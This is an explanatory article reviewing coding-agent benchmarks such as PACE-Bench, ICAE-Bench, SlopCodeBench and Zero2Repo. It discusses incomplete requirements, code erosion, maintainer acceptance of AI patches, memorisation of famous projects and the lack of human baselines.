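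| Complete result | Every test passes | At least 95 points and nothing missing |
| Model with the best result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Source of the original code | Public projects | Private company records |

The requirements may matter as much as the codebase. Liu and colleagues found that the average score was 75.0 on tasks where an agent had to infer less than a quarter of the Code Points from the PRD, and 56.8 where it had to infer more than half. The score had almost no correlation with the number of changed lines, the number of changed files or the length of the PRD. The pattern could still be due to chance, because the researchers explored twelve characteristics and the result was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for that.

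An agent working on existing software can also break features that already work. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets 20 long tasks that include new projects, added features, bug fixes and restructuring. On average, agents passed over 98% of the checks on existing behaviour, but they failed at least one in roughly 12% to 30% of their attempts. The best agent completed only 16.7% of the tasks, partly because the researchers had discarded the many candidate tasks that Codex could already do.

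Developers can find an agent useful even if it rarely delivers a whole project. Liu and colleagues tested three releases of their company's own harness with Claude Opus 4.5, and each release fully delivered one of the 43 tasks. Between February and August, as the company introduced its coding platform, monthly "code adoption", presumably the share of generated code that developers kept, rose from 64.76% to 86.37%. The average time to deliver a requirement fell from 30.36 to 14.03 days. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the company may explain part of the improvement.

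### Requirements that arrive in pieces

PACE-Bench's source records also show that the user clarified the request after the initial version in 32 of the 43 tasks. The researchers merged these clarifications into one final PRD, so the agents being tested start with a document that the original developers didn't have.

*ICAE-Bench* makes the agent find missing requirements by questioning a simulated user. Its 480 tasks cover 12 programming languages. The agent starts with a request of about 276 tokens, while the full requirements document averages 6,764. The agent can ask up to 16 questions, which a language model matches to answers written in advance. The model reveals at most three points at a time and can't add requirements of its own. Hidden test cases, each with an input and an expected output, are then used to check the finished project.

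Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of the cases and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%. Depending on the model, only 1 to 13 of the 480 projects passed every case.

Asking better questions would solve only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 uncovered 73.7% of the hidden requirements, compared with 69.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, yet scored slightly lower than Claude. In an experiment on 50 smaller projects, the researchers added all the simulated user's answers to the short request before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full PRD. They had the information but had to organise the fragments themselves. Allowing more questions didn't reliably help either. GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the cases with eight questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24, although it uncovered the most requirements with 24.

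Example cases that the agent could run produced a much larger gain. When the researchers put files containing these cases in GLM-5.1's workspace, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though the simulated user would have given it the same examples on request. With the files, the agent could check its program immediately instead of first piecing the examples together. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from having nothing to test against, so a project with a complete written specification but no runnable examples could be hard for the same reason.

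The simulated user's hidden requirements never change, whereas a real customer might try a half-finished program and realise that they wanted something else.

### Extending code that the agent wrote

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the requirements grow. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent starts a new session with no record of the previous conversation, receives a new specification, and extends its own earlier code.

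One problem asks for a program that searches source code, built over five checkpoints. The first version handles only Python files, and the second adds JavaScript and C++. The third must match patterns in the structure of the code, the fourth must also fix what it finds, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The specifications fix only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal design. If it writes the first version around the details of Python, it will have to rewrite much of the program at the second and fifth checkpoints. The hidden tests at each checkpoint include all the tests from earlier ones.

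None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of the checkpoints. An early mistake can cause every later checkpoint in a problem to fail, so the researchers also scored each checkpoint without the earlier tests, and GPT-5.5 then passed 28.1%.

They also measured code erosion, the tendency for complicated logic to pile up in a few large functions. The measure starts from cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and grows with each "if" or loop. Every function f gets a mass:

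mass(f) = complexity(f) × √(lines of code in f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4, and one large function with 100 lines and a complexity of 30. The small functions have a mass of 16 each, or 160 together, and the large one has a mass of 300, so erosion is 300/460, or 65%.

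Suppose a new feature needs about 50 more lines. If the agent adds them to the large function, that function grows to 144 lines with a complexity of 40, and erosion rises to 480/640, or 75%. If the agent instead writes two new functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 5, erosion falls to 300/510, or 59%. Both versions could pass the same tests.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the average complexity of the most complicated function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, partly because it handled seven command-line options with separate copies of nearly identical code.

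For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Small hobby projects averaged 0.33, so the difference doesn't depend on comparing agents with famous, carefully maintained software. Erosion also rose in 53% of the GitHub projects. The researchers calculate that it grows about five times as fast in the agents' code, but this comparison is weaker because a checkpoint adds a planned set of features, while a step in a project's history can be any size.

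Instructions can make the code much cleaner. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 which bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the GitHub average. But the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, and for most models the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Supplying a skeleton also reduced erosion, by about a quarter in experiments by Golatkar and colleagues.

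It isn't clear that erosion caused many of the failures. The pass rate on each checkpoint's main features fell from 64.6% to 35.5% as the problems progressed, but later features may simply be harder. If erosion were the main cause, GPT-5.5's cleaner code should have passed more checkpoints, but it passed fewer. Eroded code may cause noticeable problems only after many more changes, or when a person has to read it.

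### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

Tests of a program's output can't detect badly organised code. Golatkar and colleagues express this as a limit on the chance of success. Suppose an agent could write many programs with the right behaviour, and a quarter of the time it would write one clean enough for the user to accept. The tests can't distinguish between these programs, so adding more tests can't raise the chance of an acceptable program above one in four.

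METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues in three projects. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from a model. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or didn't properly fix the problem.

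The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate may be out of date. The human patches for these issues changed only about 17 lines on average. A reviewer would find far more to object to in a whole project, although a new project has no established conventions to break. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research in which maintainers accepted agents' larger changes less often than their smaller ones.

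Tests can also reject valid solutions, as OpenAI's audits showed, but METR found that they had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 issues it checked.

A maintainer's decision isn't a perfect measure either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by agents and found a visible technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the reason for the rest was unclear. Maintainers also accept code that doesn't work as described. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), nine of 30 accepted fixes meant to speed up software brought no significant improvement or made it slower.

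A benchmark can combine test results with judgements of code quality. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how people test such agents. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading uses hidden tests and the maintainers' list of criteria, which covers behaviour, style and project conventions. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 in October 2026. That score combines test results with code quality, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 54.6% of the patches.

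FrontierCode's tasks are fixes to existing projects, where the maintainers already know what they would accept. A benchmark designer who wanted to grade a new project this way would first have to define good structure without simply describing the reference implementation.

### Projects the model may remember

Yang and colleagues based Zero2Repo's first 11 tasks on widely used projects that models have very likely seen in training. They wanted to know whether agents could fully rebuild software the models might remember, and they expect higher scores on these tasks than on unfamiliar projects.

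The totals seem to support them. The 18 combinations of model and harness solved the first 11 tasks in 100 of 198 runs (51%) and the other six in 34 of 108 (31%). But eight of the first 11 tasks are in Python, compared with only one of the other six, and separating the languages changes the picture:

| Tasks | Python | Other languages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 | 86 of 144 (60%) | 14 of 54 (26%) | 100 of 198 (51%) |
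| Other six | 1 of 18 (6%) | 33 of 90 (37%) | 34 of 108 (31%) |

Among the non-Python tasks, agents did better on those that weren't chosen for their fame than on those that were. Of the six tasks not chosen for fame, the only Python one is prosecheck, which also includes JavaScript code and is one of the hardest tasks in the benchmark. Difficulty varies so much between tasks that a few of them determine each percentage. Only two of the 18 combinations solved Optlyn, which comes from the very popular library Click, while 13 solved klyvmap, a data-structure library in the much less common language Zig. GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed one task that was chosen for fame and one that wasn't.

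The comparison can't separate the effect of memory from the effects of programming language and difficulty, so memory may still affect the scores. A model might remember Click's design well and still fail a few of the 476 tests, and the famous projects may be harder than the others in ways that hide the benefit of remembering them.

A better experiment would change the rules of a familiar project. In Tomlparse, for example, parsing must fail if the caller's number converter returns a list. Researchers could write a second version of the PRD and tests in which the parser accepts the list, then run each agent on both versions. An agent that relies on remembered code would tend to keep the original rule. The experiment would need several such changes, since an agent could miss any one of them through carelessness.

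Private or newly written tasks avoid most of the problem. PACE-Bench's code comes from a company's internal records, and the SlopCodeBench researchers wrote their problems by hand, though popular projects inspired some of them. Yang and colleagues plan to add recently published projects and, where possible, private ones. But a benchmark that depends on new projects needs regular replacement as those projects age.

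### Whether an empty folder is realistic

Professional programmers rarely start from scratch. They often generate a project from a template, use a framework that determines much of the structure, and agree on interfaces with other teams before writing code. Golatkar and colleagues argue that people should specify the structure themselves, because skilled developers traditionally add the most value through these decisions. If they are right, a test that leaves the whole design to the agent measures a way of working that users should avoid.

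Zero2Repo gives the agent an empty folder, but its instructions allow general-purpose libraries and tools. The agent could therefore start from a template of its choice if one is available offline.

Orlanski and colleagues argue for leaving the design to the agent. An agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own early decisions if it works in a codebase that people designed, or if the benchmark replaces its code with a reference solution between steps. In the code-search problem, giving the agent a ready-made structure for adding languages would remove the decision that the problem is meant to test.

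Starting from an empty folder isn't enough to test design. In Zero2Repo, the agent submits its project once and nobody extends it, so a program with a clumsy structure can get full marks. Structure starts to matter when the agent has to extend the program to meet a later requirement, as it does in SlopCodeBench.

Whether an empty folder is a realistic starting point also depends on who will use the agent. A company that wants new features in an old application would learn more from a test like PACE-Bench. Someone who wants a small tool for their own work, and has no programmers or existing code, does start with an empty folder. For other cases, a test designer could give every agent the same template, with build settings and folder conventions but nothing specific to the task. That would save some routine work and leave the important design decisions to the agent.

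### The missing human results

None of these benchmarks reports how well programmers do on the same tasks under the same conditions. Zero2Repo had no human participants. *LongCLI-Bench* has human-written solutions, which show that its tasks are possible, and estimates that an expert would need more than 1,000 minutes for an average task. But it doesn't report how often an expert would succeed. *SlopCodeBench* compares the quality of agents' code with that of GitHub projects, but the programmers on those projects were doing different work.

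PACE-Bench's accepted patches came from conversations between developers and a coding agent, so they are not a human baseline. The Code Points are partly based on those patches, which gives the patches an advantage. The grader still marked seven Code Points as missing from them, and business experts agreed. A change with even one missing point does not count as fully delivered, so up to seven of the 43 changes that the company accepted would have fallen short.

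The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. The models' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test score, and adjusting for this human baseline reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

A similar comparison with human programmers could change how people read Zero2Repo's solve rates. A skilled programmer who wrote a TOML parser without seeing any of the 302 hidden tests might well fail one or two, and the task would count as unsolved. Nobody knows whether GPT-6 Astra's 15 out of 17 is better or worse than such a programmer's score would be. If five programmers each attempted all 17 tasks under the agents' two-hour limit, the experiment would take at most 170 hours of work. Most of them would probably run out of time on the larger projects, so a useful baseline would also need a second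 set of attempts with several days for each task.
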